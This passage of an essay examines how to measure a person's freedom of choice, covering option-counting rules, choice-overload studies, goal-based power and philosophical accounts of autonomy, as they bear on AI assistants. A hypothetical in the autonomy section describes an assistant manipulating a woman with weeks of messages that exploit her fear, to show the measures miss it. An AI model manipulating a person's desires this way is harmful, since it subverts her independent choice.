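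It is also unclear what counts as one option. The woman's outcomes in the hall with four doors were four rooms, worth 2 bits. If the record also noted which of five kitchen chairs she sits on, she would have eight outcomes and 3 bits, even though the house is the same. The level of detail can also change which of two choices ranks higher. A choice between the kitchen and the garden is worth less than a choice among three bedrooms if each place counts as one outcome, but more if each kitchen chair counts separately and each bedroom still counts as one. The designers of an AI system settle what counts as an option when they decide what its record of the world contains, perhaps without noticing that this affects how the system measures freedom.

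The original definition of empowerment partly avoided counting trivial differences as extra options, because it used the agent's own sensor readings and so counted outcomes the agent couldn't tell apart as one. Measures that use the full state of the environment count those outcomes separately. Even under the original definition, a person could gain options by buying stronger glasses, because they could then tell more outcomes apart.

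### The best option, and options for uncertain tastes

The quickest way to solve Sen's problem is to return to the economists' usual rule, under which A R B whenever the best option in A is at least as good for this person as the best option in B. Walking then ranks above hopping, adding hopping to walking changes nothing, and adding a second walking route rarely matters. But the rule gives no value to any option except the best, so Jill is again no better off with a wide range of careers than with engineering alone.

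The rule also depends on who chooses. Foster points out that if chance picked an outcome from the set, adding a poor option could leave a person worse off, and if a mortal enemy picked, extra options could only do harm. People who choose badly for themselves are somewhere between these cases and the perfect chooser that the rule assumes. An assistant that ranked option sets this way would also have to infer what the person likes best, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

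A ranking of option sets can take into account both the number of options and the quality of the best one. One rule ranks sets by their best option and uses the number of options to break ties, while another ranks them by number and uses the best option to break ties. If someone prefers x to y and y to z, the first rule puts {x} above {y, z} and the second puts {y, z} above {x}. A more cautious rule ranks two sets only when number and quality agree, so it leaves this pair unranked.

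Averaging the two looks more reasonable, but it can produce odd reversals. In an example from Foster, set A has three options and its best scores 7, while B has four options and its best scores 5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so A is ahead. Give both sets the same new option, with a score of 8, and the averages become 6 and 6.5, which puts B ahead. Each set has gained the same thing and the order has flipped. (The economist Nicolas Gravel also argued in the 1990s that it is difficult to rank option sets by freedom and preference together.)

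People also have reason to want options beyond their current favourite because their tastes may change before they choose. The economist David Kreps formalized this in 1979 as a preference for flexibility. Someone who prefers fish today may still want a menu with both fish and steak for next Friday. Kenneth Arrow later proposed assigning a probability to each set of tastes the person might have by then. His measure of a menu is how well the person would do with its best option under each set of tastes, averaged using those probabilities.

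Under Arrow's rule, counting options gives the right ranking when every order of preference among the outcomes is equally likely. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and a person gets 4 points for their favourite, 3 for their second choice, 2 for their third and 1 for their last. Averaged over all 24 orders, the score is 2.5 with one option, 3.33 with two, 3.75 with three and 4 with all four. Which options they are makes no difference, so the ranking is the one in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Treating all orders as equally likely is the same assumption of complete ignorance that supported empowerment as an aim for an uninformed assistant. If some orders are more likely than others, the ranking can change. For the woman who almost certainly wants to go home on Friday night, Arrow's rule ranks the taxi above the pass to three other places.

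This approach requires someone to supply the probabilities and a common scale for how much each possible self would care. Foster's more cautious version, "effective freedom", requires neither. It ranks a set of options A at least as high as a set B only if A would serve the person at least as well under every possible taste. But this leaves a great many pairs of sets unranked. If every order of preference is possible, A can rank above B only when it contains everything in B and something more.

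All of these rules value options as insurance against uncertain or changing tastes. Once a person's tastes are settled and known, the extra options add no value, and Jill's options are again worth only as much as engineering.

### Options that a reasonable person might want

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden considered the preferences a reasonable person could have in the chooser's position, whether or not the chooser has them. They call an option significant if at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and makes no difference otherwise. A Buddhist temple in town can therefore add to a convinced Methodist's freedom, because some reasonable people choose Buddhism, whereas permission to hop home adds nothing to anyone's freedom.

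Jones and Sugden also kept the no-choice axiom, and Barberà and colleagues reproduce the proof that the combination is inconsistent. Every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, so walking is significant when added to {hop}, and {walk, hop} gives more freedom than {hop}. By the no-choice axiom, {hop} and {walk} give equal freedom. But hopping is insignificant when added to {walk}, so {walk} and {walk, hop} also give equal freedom. Together these imply that {walk, hop} gives more freedom than itself. If all reasonable people prefer the same option in even one pair, at least one axiom must be dropped, and after Sen's example the no-choice axiom is the natural one to drop.

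In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu themselves proposed two rules that count only options that some reasonable person would choose. The simpler rule counts an option only if at least one such person would consider it the best in its set, so hopping doesn't count when walking is also available. But the rule still gives {walk} and {hop} one point each, because the only option in a set is always the best one in it. Three terrible options can also still tie with three excellent ones.

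The other rule also strikes out an option if every reasonable person would find something better in the rival set. Walking now beats hopping by 1 to 0, which answers Sen's objection. But two sets can now tie with a third without tying with each other. Suppose everyone prefers a fast train to a slow train on the same line, while reasonable people disagree about trains, bicycles and cars. The set {fast train} ties with {car}, and it also ties with {slow train, bicycle}, because the slow train does not count against the fast one. But {slow train, bicycle} beats {car} by 2 to 1, because some reasonable people would take the slow train over a car. An assistant that used this rule to choose among several arrangements could reach different answers depending on which pairs it compared.

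Somebody also has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and the chooser's own may not be among them. Barberà and colleagues note that Jones and Sugden take the list as given. Goal-based power likewise requires somebody to choose the list of possible goals. If designers leave out the goal of hopping home, being able to hop adds no power, but they have decided for the person that nobody would want to hop. Sugden raised a further doubt about significant options. A person may have to think hard about three closely matched options. Adding a fourth that is plainly better than all of them increases freedom under the rule, even though the person no longer has a serious choice to make.

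Clemens Puppe avoided the list of reasonable preferences by starting from a ranking of sets by freedom. An option is essential in a set if removing it would reduce freedom, as the temple is if closing it would leave the townspeople less free. Puppe, who later developed the idea with Xu, required that every set contain at least one essential option, that a set offer the same freedom as its essential options alone, and that a larger set never rank below one it contains. Under these conditions, adding B's options to A brings no gain exactly when every essential option in the combined set was already in A. The conditions do little to rank the many pairs of sets where each offers something essential. They also don't identify the essential options, so two people could accept all of them and still disagree about whether hopping is essential.

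A ranking of option sets by freedom can behave as if it were based on a list of possible preferences, even if its author never wrote one down. Suppose we also require that if adding an option to a large set increases freedom, adding it to any smaller set inside that one must do so too. Barberà and colleagues explain that, by a theorem of Kreps, some collection of preference orders then accounts for every case in which adding options increases freedom. The collection need not be unique.

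### Counting different options, and weighing them

The obvious fix for the ten ways of walking to work is to say that a new option increases freedom if it is dissimilar to every option already there, and otherwise adds nothing. But this rule can contradict itself. Suppose a 20-minute walk is similar to a 30-minute walk, and a 30-minute walk is similar to a 40-minute walk, but the 20- and 40-minute walks are not similar to each other. If we start with the 20-minute walk and add the 30 and then the 40, freedom never increases, because each new walk is similar to one already in the set. If we add the 40 first, freedom increases, because the 40 is dissimilar to the 20, and adding the 30 then changes nothing. The rule therefore implies that the three walks together offer the same freedom as the 20-minute walk alone, and also that they offer more.

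Counting groups of similar options avoids the contradiction, since the smallest number of groups that covers all three walks is two. But adding the 40-minute walk to the other two then raises the count, even though it resembles one of them, which violates the principle behind the repair. The philosopher Martin van Hees wrote in 2004 about difficulties with basing freedom of choice on diversity. Several competing proposals exist for measuring diversity, and all of them require a judgement about which differences matter. Most people don't care which side of the street they walk on, but someone avoiding a dog might. Diversity alone also doesn't solve Sen's problem, because three terrible options can be very different from one another.

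Options could also carry weights, and the freedom a set offers would be their sum. Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy derived a rule of this form from the scarcity of options in a society. Barberà and colleagues describe the rule's two axioms: a set always gives more freedom than any smaller set it contains, and merely reallocating options among people can't make everyone freer. Giving terrible options low weights would answer Sen's objection. But a sum treats each option separately, so whatever the weights, the south-side walk must add as much freedom for the walker, who already has the north side, as for the cyclist.

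### Carter's defence of freedom as such

All of these repairs except pure diversity make the measure of freedom depend partly on some judgement about the worth of options. The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks this misses part of what is valuable about being free. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) he argued that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning value that we can't reduce to the value of the particular things a person is free to do. One reason is that we don't know what we will want or what we may discover to be worth doing, so it makes sense to want more freedom even when we can't say what we want to be free to do.

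Someone who measures freedom by counting options can answer Sen that a person who can only hop home and a person who can only walk home are equally free, though the one who can walk is better off. On this reply, Sen's example shows that freedom isn't the only thing that matters, which nobody need deny, but not that counting mismeasures freedom.

Carter also replies to the problem of description. He would measure how much action is open to a person by its extent in space and time, so dividing an action into finer ones does not increase the total. That seems right for the kitchen chairs, but it makes the freedom to run around in a large field count for more than the freedom to mark a ballot paper.

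Applied to an AI system, the defence strengthens the case for empowerment as a measure of freedom but weakens the case for it as a measure of welfare. If the hopper and the walker are equally free but unequally well off, an assistant that tracks only freedom will miss the inequality. The appeal to ignorance resembles the argument from unknown goals, but it concerns what a person will one day discover to be worth wanting, which an assistant can't learn as easily as what she wants now.

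### What people say about freedom and about better plans

Whether people value choice in itself is partly a question of fact. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) tested this with 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each needed a minor operation and four days in hospital. Each man's insurance plan let him choose from a different set of hospitals. Each hospital had one rating out of 100 for its staff, excluding doctors, and another for comfort. Participants learned that the choice of hospital would not affect either man's health.

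Participants compared 15 pairs of plans, with at most three hospitals in each. For every pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. The table shows four of the comparisons. For each question, the remaining participants called the two plans equal.

| Smaller plan | Larger plan | Larger gives more freedom | Larger is better | Smaller is better |
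|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar hospitals | The same two and another similar one | 72.9% | 52.2% | 8.1% |
| Two similar hospitals | The same two and a clearly different one | 75.3% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Two good hospitals | The same two and a very bad one (staff 20, comfort 30) | 55.2% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| One very good hospital | Three much worse ones | 68.5% | 15.9% | 72.5% |

When asked about freedom, most people counted options. Ferreira and colleagues compared each person's answers with 23 rules from the theoretical literature, allowing for random mistakes. Pure counting was the best match for 38% of people, and pure counting or a closely related rule was the best match for 68%. Rules based on what a reasonable person might prefer were the best match for only 3%. Similarity between options made hardly any difference, as the first two rows show. People were more evenly divided on Sen's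 objection. When two plans each offered a single hospital, one clearly better than the other, 55% said the plans gave the same freedom and 42% said the plan with the better hospital gave more.

On the question about the better plan, by contrast, only 16% of people fitted a counting rule, while 37% fitted rules based mainly on the best hospital and another 16% fitted the rules about reasonable preferences. No single rule covered more than 14%. So counting describes rather well what people mean by freedom, but it poorly captures what they think makes one person's options better than another's.

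The researchers counted participants as valuing freedom for its own sake when they preferred the plan they said gave more freedom, even though they said the other plan's best hospital was at least as good. Participants faced an average of 7.15 such conflicts and preferred the freer plan in 3.42 of them, or 48%. Of those who faced any conflict, 85% preferred the freer plan at least once. When the other plan's best hospital was strictly better, participants preferred the freer plan in 27% of cases.

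The 85% is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who chose the freer plan by mistake one time in ten would have about a 52% chance of doing so at least once in seven tries. The 48% is harder to explain as error, and the researchers argue that mistakes would more often hide the effect than create it. Uncertainty about tastes also can't explain why anyone would want access to a hospital that is worse in every respect.

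But passing the test doesn't always show that someone likes having more options, because participants also pass if they call the smaller plan both freer and better. In the case of the very bad hospital, about 1,660 people passed, yet only about 1,206 of all participants said that the larger plan was better. At least 450 of those who passed must therefore have called the smaller plan both freer and better. They may have felt freer without the bad option, which is closer to Sen's view than to Carter's.

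The results were similar across the ten countries. After adjustment for differences between the samples, the share of people who used some form of counting to judge freedom ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal. However, participants were judging hypothetical choices by other people, and they all answered the question about the better plan after a question that had made them think about freedom. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by two of them, Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, in which people choosing things for their own use valued a menu less than its best item. People can easily overlook the effort of choosing, which grows with the length of the menu, when someone else has to do it.

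### A compromise measure

Fayard and colleagues try to combine the value and variety of options in one number. Their measure applies to capability sets, which contain the kinds of life a person could really achieve. They describe each option by its scores on several dimensions, such as nourishment and mobility. An option adds nothing if another option is at least as good on every dimension. So hopping adds nothing when walking is available, and neither would the very bad hospital, although most of Ferreira and colleagues' participants thought it did add freedom.

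With two dimensions, one can draw each option as a point on a graph and shade the rectangle between it and the origin. The shaded region covers everything that the person could achieve or better. A second option close to the first adds only a sliver to the region, and a very different one may add a lot. The measure adds up value over the whole region A^D:

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, over all points a in A^D

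Here v(a) is how much the person values point a, and the function φ sets how much weight high values get. If φ is constant, Φ is proportional to the area. The more steeply φ rises, the more Φ depends on the best options rather than on having a broad spread of them.

The choice of φ can matter a great deal. In the paper's main example, set A has one option, (10, 3). Set B has eight options, evenly spaced from (1, 8) to (8, 1), and set C has two, (2, 10) and (5, 5). The value of each option is the sum of its scores.

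| Option set | Value of best option | Φ with φ = v | Φ with φ = v² | Φ with φ = √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one option | 13 | 195 | 1,540 | 74.0 |
| B: eight options | 9 | 204 | 1,302 | 84.0 |
| C: two options | 12 | 210 | 1,476 | 83.6 |

Three reasonable-looking weightings each rank a different one first. C comes first when options count in proportion to their value, A when high values get extra weight, and B when high values get less weight. Simply counting options would put B first, with 8 options against 2 and 1, and comparing only the best option in each would put A first.

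The measure handles all three problems with counting fairly well. Terrible options add little because their region is small and low in value, near-duplicates add very little area, and splitting an option into several almost identical ones hardly changes the region. The ranking can still depend on how the options are described, because it depends on the scale used for each dimension. Changing the units from metres to feet makes no difference, but recording the square of a distance instead of the distance itself could, because it stretches some parts of the region more than others. An option that scores zero on one dimension also adds no area, however well it does on the other. With more than two dimensions, the calculation becomes heavy because the method in the paper goes through every combination of undominated options, which means over a million combinations for 20 such options.

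An assistant that used the measure would need to know v, how much the person values each outcome, and φ, how much she cares about having the others available. Fayard and colleagues leave how to determine φ to future work. People might not have a settled answer. In the example, an assistant that guessed wrong could give someone only the option (10, 3) when she would have preferred a choice of eight.

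## When more options make choosing worse

Most of the rankings of option sets described so far treat an extra option as harmless at worst, since a person can always ignore it. Psychologists and philosophers have objected to this, but their objection combines three claims that need different evidence:

- People with a large menu choose worse, because they more often pick something that doesn't serve their goal.
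- People with a large menu are less satisfied with what they pick, even when it is just as good.
- An extra option can harm someone who never takes it.

Most of the experiments measured how satisfied people were or whether they picked anything. These experiments therefore give little direct evidence about mistakes, the problem that the main proposal for repairing goal-based power addresses.

### The jam study

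The best-known experiment appeared in *When Choice is Demotivating*, which the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store in California. Everyone who came to the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The table with 24 jams attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30% at the table with 6 jams (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*).

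It is hard to say whether this harmed anyone. Some shoppers may have wanted jam but given up on finding the right one, while others may have decided they had enough at home. The result doesn't show that anyone bought a worse jam, because Iyengar and Lepper counted only purchases.

Their other studies are more directly relevant to the claims about satisfaction and mistakes. People who chose from 30 chocolates found the choice more enjoyable than people who chose from 6, but also more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, while the other group rated theirs 6.3. At the end, 12% of the people who chose from 30 took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48% of those who chose from 6. In another study, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

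Not choosing can also be expensive. In 2004, Iyengar and two colleagues reported that employees were less likely to join any of their employer's retirement savings plans when the employer offered more of them. Going without a retirement plan is more serious than going without jam, but the finding is a correlation, and employers that offer many plans may differ from the rest in other ways.

Attempts to repeat the experiments failed to reproduce the effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne reran the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found practically no difference between the small and large displays. Rainer Greifeneder found no difference for exotic chocolates. Scheibehenne's doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* (2008), covers three replications with a total of 850 participants, and none produced the effect. He then ran six laboratory experiments with another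 595 people to test several conditions that might cause it, and ruled out most of them.

### When overload appears

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Peter Todd later combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. They expressed each result in standard deviations, with a positive figure when the large menu did worse. The average was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), so menu size made almost no difference on average.

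But the individual results varied far more than chance would explain. Some of the studies had tested the same choice under two conditions, and these pairs suggest a reason:

| Choice | Easier condition | Effect | Harder condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | Clear prior preference | −0.36 | No clear preference | 0.72 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | One attribute to compare | −0.12 | Six attributes | 0.81 |
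| 6 or 30 MP3 players | Four attributes to compare | −0.28 | Nine attributes | 0.54 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

In every row, the larger menu was harmless or helpful under the easier condition and harmful under the harder one. Averaging the two results for the first set of chocolates would give only 0.18, which describes neither group. These are selected cases, however, and some are very small. The study in the last row had 21 people in each condition. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that journal articles reported about 0.27 standard deviations more overload than unpublished manuscripts, and that later experiments reported less than earlier ones. Of the conditions in the table, their analysis confirmed only the one in the first row across studies. People who knew the products or already had a preference did better with more options.

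*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and reached a different conclusion. It found that overload becomes more likely when the options are complex to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to keep the effort down. After accounting for these conditions, it found a statistically significant overall effect of a larger menu. This is compatible with an average of zero, because gains under easy conditions can cancel losses under hard ones. For an assistant deciding how many options to offer someone, the conditions are more useful to know than either average.

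What the researchers measured also matters. The strongest results in favour of large menus came from experiments by Kahn and Wansink, who recorded how many jelly beans people ate. People ate more when there were more kinds and the display was well organized, which is not obviously a better outcome for them. Chernev and colleagues found that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and wanting to switch afterwards were about equally good measures of overload. All four reflect how people feel about a choice or whether they commit to it. Someone might choose a better camera from a large range and still be less pleased with it, because the range had raised her expectations or because the camera she turned down was nearly as good. A hedonist would count that as a loss of welfare, but someone who judged the choice by the quality of the camera would not.

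UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* summarizes the largest recent test, which Xiaoyang Long and seven co-authors published in 2024. For two months in 2020, shoppers on Alibaba's platforms received a follow-up message if they asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes. The message, which more than 1.6 million people viewed, showed that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Messages with two products led to the most clicks and purchases, and those with three or four did worse. The researchers attributed about two-thirds of the fall in purchases to people who never started looking. The drop was steeper for expensive products and during the working week.

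This is good evidence that three suggestions can put off more buyers than two. But the experiment changed only what the message displayed. Every other product on the platform was still for sale, so a shopper who saw two products had the same options as one who saw four. The researchers also measured success by purchases, which are what the seller wants, but a shopper who closed the message without buying anything may have been content.

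Current evidence supports choice overload only under particular conditions, mostly when people don't know what they want or find the options hard to compare. It doesn't support a general rule that more options leave people less satisfied, and it gives even less reason to think an assistant should remove options instead of showing fewer at a time.

### Options that do harm without being taken

None of these experiments tested whether an option can harm someone who doesn't take it. In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that it can. His reasons include the effort of deciding, responsibility for the outcome, and pressure from others to take the option.

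The effort of deciding is the easiest to put in numbers. Suppose a shopper values each jam on a table somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and always recognizes the best of the jams she tastes. The best of k jams is worth k/(k + 1) on average, which is 0.86 for 6 jams and 0.96 for 24. If the time and trouble of each tasting subtract 0.01, she is left with 0.80 from 6 jams and 0.72 from 24, so she is worse off tasting all 24 even though she makes no mistakes. The ideal number is 9, which leaves her with 0.81.

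Extra options are no burden to someone who can stop before considering them all. An economist would point out that a person offered 24 samples could taste nine and walk away. That helps less if she feels she ought to compare everything, or can't tell which options are safe to skip, as with the clauses of an insurance policy. The effort of deciding therefore depends on the person and on how the options appear, as well as on their number.

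A new option can make people responsible for a choice even if they ignore it. Before prenatal tests existed, parents had no say in whether a child would be born with a genetic condition, and nobody could ask them to account for it. Once a test is available, parents can still go without it, but doing so is now a decision. Relatives or doctors may hold parents who decline it responsible for the outcome, and the parents may blame themselves.

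An extra option can also leave someone worse off when other people want them to use it. A night clerk at a petrol station who can't open the safe is of little use to a robber. If the manager gives him the key, he has one more option, but a robber now has a reason to threaten him. People sometimes give up such options on purpose. Or suppose an office starts letting staff volunteer for weekend work. A woman who wants her weekends free can still refuse, but her manager will know that she refused, and colleagues who accept may resent her for it.

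Dworkin's argument shows that even if a person never makes mistakes, ignoring an extra option may not protect her from its effects, because the option can change what other people do and what they hold her responsible for. The argument doesn't show that extra options are usually bad. A prenatal test is very valuable to many parents, and many workers would welcome the extra pay.

### The best menu size

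Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by adding up how reliably she could attain each possible goal, so a larger menu can lower her power if it makes her more prone to mistakes. They work this out for someone choosing among k items, each a separate possible goal.

They assume that she errs in a Boltzmann pattern, meaning that her chance of picking an item is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its value to her. The item she wants has a value of 1 and every other item has a value of 0. The wanted item therefore has a weight of e^β, and each of the k − 1 others has a weight of e⁰ = 1. Her chance of getting what she wants is

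C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

With β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. Since C is the same whichever item she wants, her goal-based power is

I = log₂ (k × C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C

A longer menu raises the first term, because there are more goals to attain, and lowers the second, because she attains each less reliably. To find the best k, treat it as a continuous number and set the derivative to zero. This gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and therefore

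k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 6.4. Here is how the measures compare at several menu sizes:

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Goal-based power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 bits | 4.58 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

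With 41 or more jars, she has less goal-based power than with one jar and no choice to make. Empowerment keeps rising as jars are added because she always gets the jar she picks up. Effective empowerment doesn't reflect mistakes in choosing either, since someone who takes one of 100 jars at random scores the full 6.64 bits.

This improves on counting options, but the number 6 means little because it depends on β. Its match with the small table in the jam study is a coincidence. With ζ kept at 2, the best menu has about 2 items if β is 1 and 54 if β is 4. An assistant would need to estimate β for each person and each kind of choice.

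The value of ζ matters just as much. With ζ at 1.1, the best menu has 64 items. With ζ at 1, there is no best size, because power keeps rising towards 2.89 bits as the menu grows. So the peak requires both mistakes and the preference for reliability that Heitzig and Potham built into the measure.

The effect of that preference is clearest when the assistant doesn't know what the person wants. Suppose there are 100 jams, each equally likely to be her favourite, and the assistant picks 6 at random to show her. Her favourite is among the 6 only 6% of the time, and she then finds it 60% of the time, so she gets it in 3.6% of cases. If the assistant showed her all 100, she would get it in 6.9% of cases. The shorter menu has more goal-based power but makes her less likely to get what she wants. Cutting the menu to 6 would help her only if the assistant had a fairly good idea of which 6 to keep.

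Sorting the jams works better than removing them. Suppose the 100 jams are on ten shelves of ten, and she chooses a shelf and then a jar, with the same β at each step. She gets each step right 45% of the time and both right 20% of the time, compared with 7% when she chooses from all 100 at once. Ignoring the small delay, her goal-based power is 2.05 bits, nearly twice the figure for a menu of 6. The formula is therefore better read as a guide to how many options to show at once. Heitzig and Potham also allow β to differ between situations, which would give an AI system a reason to help people choose more reliably, for instance by labelling the shelves.

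However, the model fits the experiments rather poorly. It describes someone who knows what she wants but sometimes picks something else. In the experiments, people with a clear preference generally did well with large menus, and overload affected mainly those who weren't sure what they wanted. An assistant could represent this uncertainty by a low β, but that treats a person who has no favourite jam as if she had one and kept failing to pick it. The model also counts it as a total failure when someone reaches for raspberry and gets strawberry, although with 100 jams on the table there are probably several she would like almost as much.

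The measure barely accounts for regret. Being content with one's choice could be one of many possible goals, but the neutrality axiom prevents it from counting for more than the others.

Effort lowers goal-based power only through delay. If the assistant replaced the ten shelves with seven yes-or-no questions, each with the same β, she would get the jam she wanted 41% of the time and her power would be about 4.1 bits. With a discount factor of 0.99 per question, the seven steps would reduce that by only 0.2 bits. A system that maximized goal-based power would therefore ask her all seven questions to choose one jar of jam.

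The menu calculation leaves out pressure because it involves only one person. The full measure includes a model of how other people behave, so it could register the clerk's loss if the system predicted the robber's threat and the harm that would follow. The office is a harder case. The woman who refuses weekend work can still have her weekend off, so that goal is as attainable as before, and volunteering is now attainable too. The measure therefore counts the new scheme only as an increase in her power.

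## What people value about choosing for themselves

The woman who wants her weekends free could still volunteer or refuse if the manager's displeasure grew into a threat to her job, but many people would say that she was no longer choosing for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, which is the ability to act, on some views with enough power to make one's desires effective, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Measures of empowerment are mostly about the ability to act.

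### Raz's three conditions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life, which requires the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Raz used two imagined cases to show what an adequate range of choices is. In the first, a man has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and is in no pain, but he can choose only whether to eat now or a little later, sleep now or later, and scratch his left ear or not. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Staying alive takes all her strength and ingenuity, and she never has a moment to think about anything else. Raz thought that neither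 has an adequate range, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all matters of life and death. He thought that shaping a life takes a mixture of large, lasting choices and small ones.

The man in the pit and the hunted woman both score fairly well on the formal measures. If the man's three choices are independent, he can bring about 8 outcomes, which gives him 3 bits of empowerment. He also has 3 bits of goal-based power if those outcomes are possible goals, since the goals he can't reach from the pit don't change the sum. The woman in the hall with four doors has only 2 bits. The hunted woman may score even higher than the man. On open ground like the grid in the 2005 papers, five moves would give her 5.93 bits as long as she stays ahead of the animal. Measuring over a longer horizon would include the risk that it catches her, but in Raz's story she keeps escaping and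 still lacks autonomy.

A person's range can become inadequate even as her options multiply. Suppose an elderly woman has 16 ways to spend a day while she lives in her own flat, among them visiting friends and helping in a charity shop. She moves to a care home that won't let her out but offers 32 combinations of meals and television programmes, and her score rises from 4 bits to 5. This resembles Sen's complaint that counting ignores how good the options are, except that here the meals may be excellent. She has lost the chance to decide anything that matters beyond the day. (New options can also displace old ones that people have built their lives around. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with the creative destruction of markets.)

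Mental abilities can decline while every option stays open. Suppose a man lets an AI assistant run his finances. At the start he understands the four plans on offer. Ten years later he can still have any of them by asking, so his power is still 2 bits, but he can no longer say what the plans involve or why he might prefer one.

Heitzig and Potham propose that the system assume a small chance that it will stop working, or start acting at random or even against people's power, so that it has a reason not to let people depend on it. Suppose the man would have 0 bits without the assistant and the assumed chance of a breakdown is 1%. With the formula's weights for risk and inequality all set to 1, his position is worth −log₂(0.99 × 2⁻² + 0.01 × 2⁰), or 1.96 bits, compared with 2 bits for a man who can manage alone. The system would therefore teach him only if the lessons reduced his power in other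 ways by less than 0.04 bits. Assuming a higher chance of failure would strengthen the incentive, but the system would still treat dependence as a problem only because the assistant might break down.

Independence is the hardest condition for option measures to capture. Raz observed that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged but distorts how she reaches decisions and forms goals. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one near her family and one abroad. The foreign employer gives her an assistant, which sends her messages for weeks that exploit her fear of disappointing people, until she wants the job abroad. The table gives her score in bits, with the two jobs as the only possible goals.

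| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is undecided | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She has thought it over and wants the job abroad | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant has manipulated her into wanting the job abroad | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She is undecided, and the assistant has swapped the labels on the contracts | 1 | 1 | minus infinity |

Goal-based power does respond to the swapped labels, because she would sign for the wrong job whichever one she wanted. But none of the measures distinguishes a woman who has made up her own mind from one whose mind the assistant has made up for her. Effective empowerment falls to zero in both cases because she has become predictable.

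For goal-based power, the cause is its neutrality between goals, which also gives her some protection. A system that maximized goal-based power would gain nothing by changing what she wants, whereas a system that maximized satisfied wants could gain a good deal by getting her to want whatever was easiest to provide. But the formula gives the system no reason to stop the employer from changing what she wants.

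Who limits a person's options may also matter. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's account of autonomy is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated. A woman who can't leave her house for a weekend can reach the same outcomes whether a snowdrift or a jealous husband is blocking the door, but only the husband subjects her to his will.

### Endorsing one's own desires

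In a 1971 essay on how people regard their own desires, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but also wants not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug, he does what he desires but still feels defeated. Frankfurt meant his analysis as an account of free will, and later writers adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

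Suppose a man usually reads or sees friends in the evening, and can do either whenever he likes. He then installs a video app. He can still do everything he could before and now has a third option, so his empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But within a month he opens the app on 60% of the evenings when he means to do something else, and he wishes he didn't. A good model of his behaviour would predict that he always succeeds when he means to watch videos, but attains each of his other two goals only 40% of the time. With an exponent of 2, his goal-based power therefore falls from 1 bit to log₂(1 + 0.16 + 0.16), or 0.40 bits.

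Suppose his brother has the same habit but is glad of it. The brother would also open the app on 60% of the evenings when he meant to read, so he also scores 0.40 bits. But on an endorsement account, he governs himself in a way that the first man does not.

Gerald Dworkin at first held that people are autonomous only if they identify with the desires they act on. By 1988 he had dropped this condition and asked instead, among other things, that people be able to question whether they identify with those desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes his further condition of procedural independence, under which a person's reflection must be free of manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. Any values are compatible with autonomy if the person reaches them this way. It is hard to say which conditioning is unacceptable, because everyone's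 values come partly from their upbringing.

### Wants that shrink to fit

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes*, his 1983 book on irrationality, to illustrate adaptive preferences, which are wants that people unknowingly adjust to what they think they can have. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off. Elster replied that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

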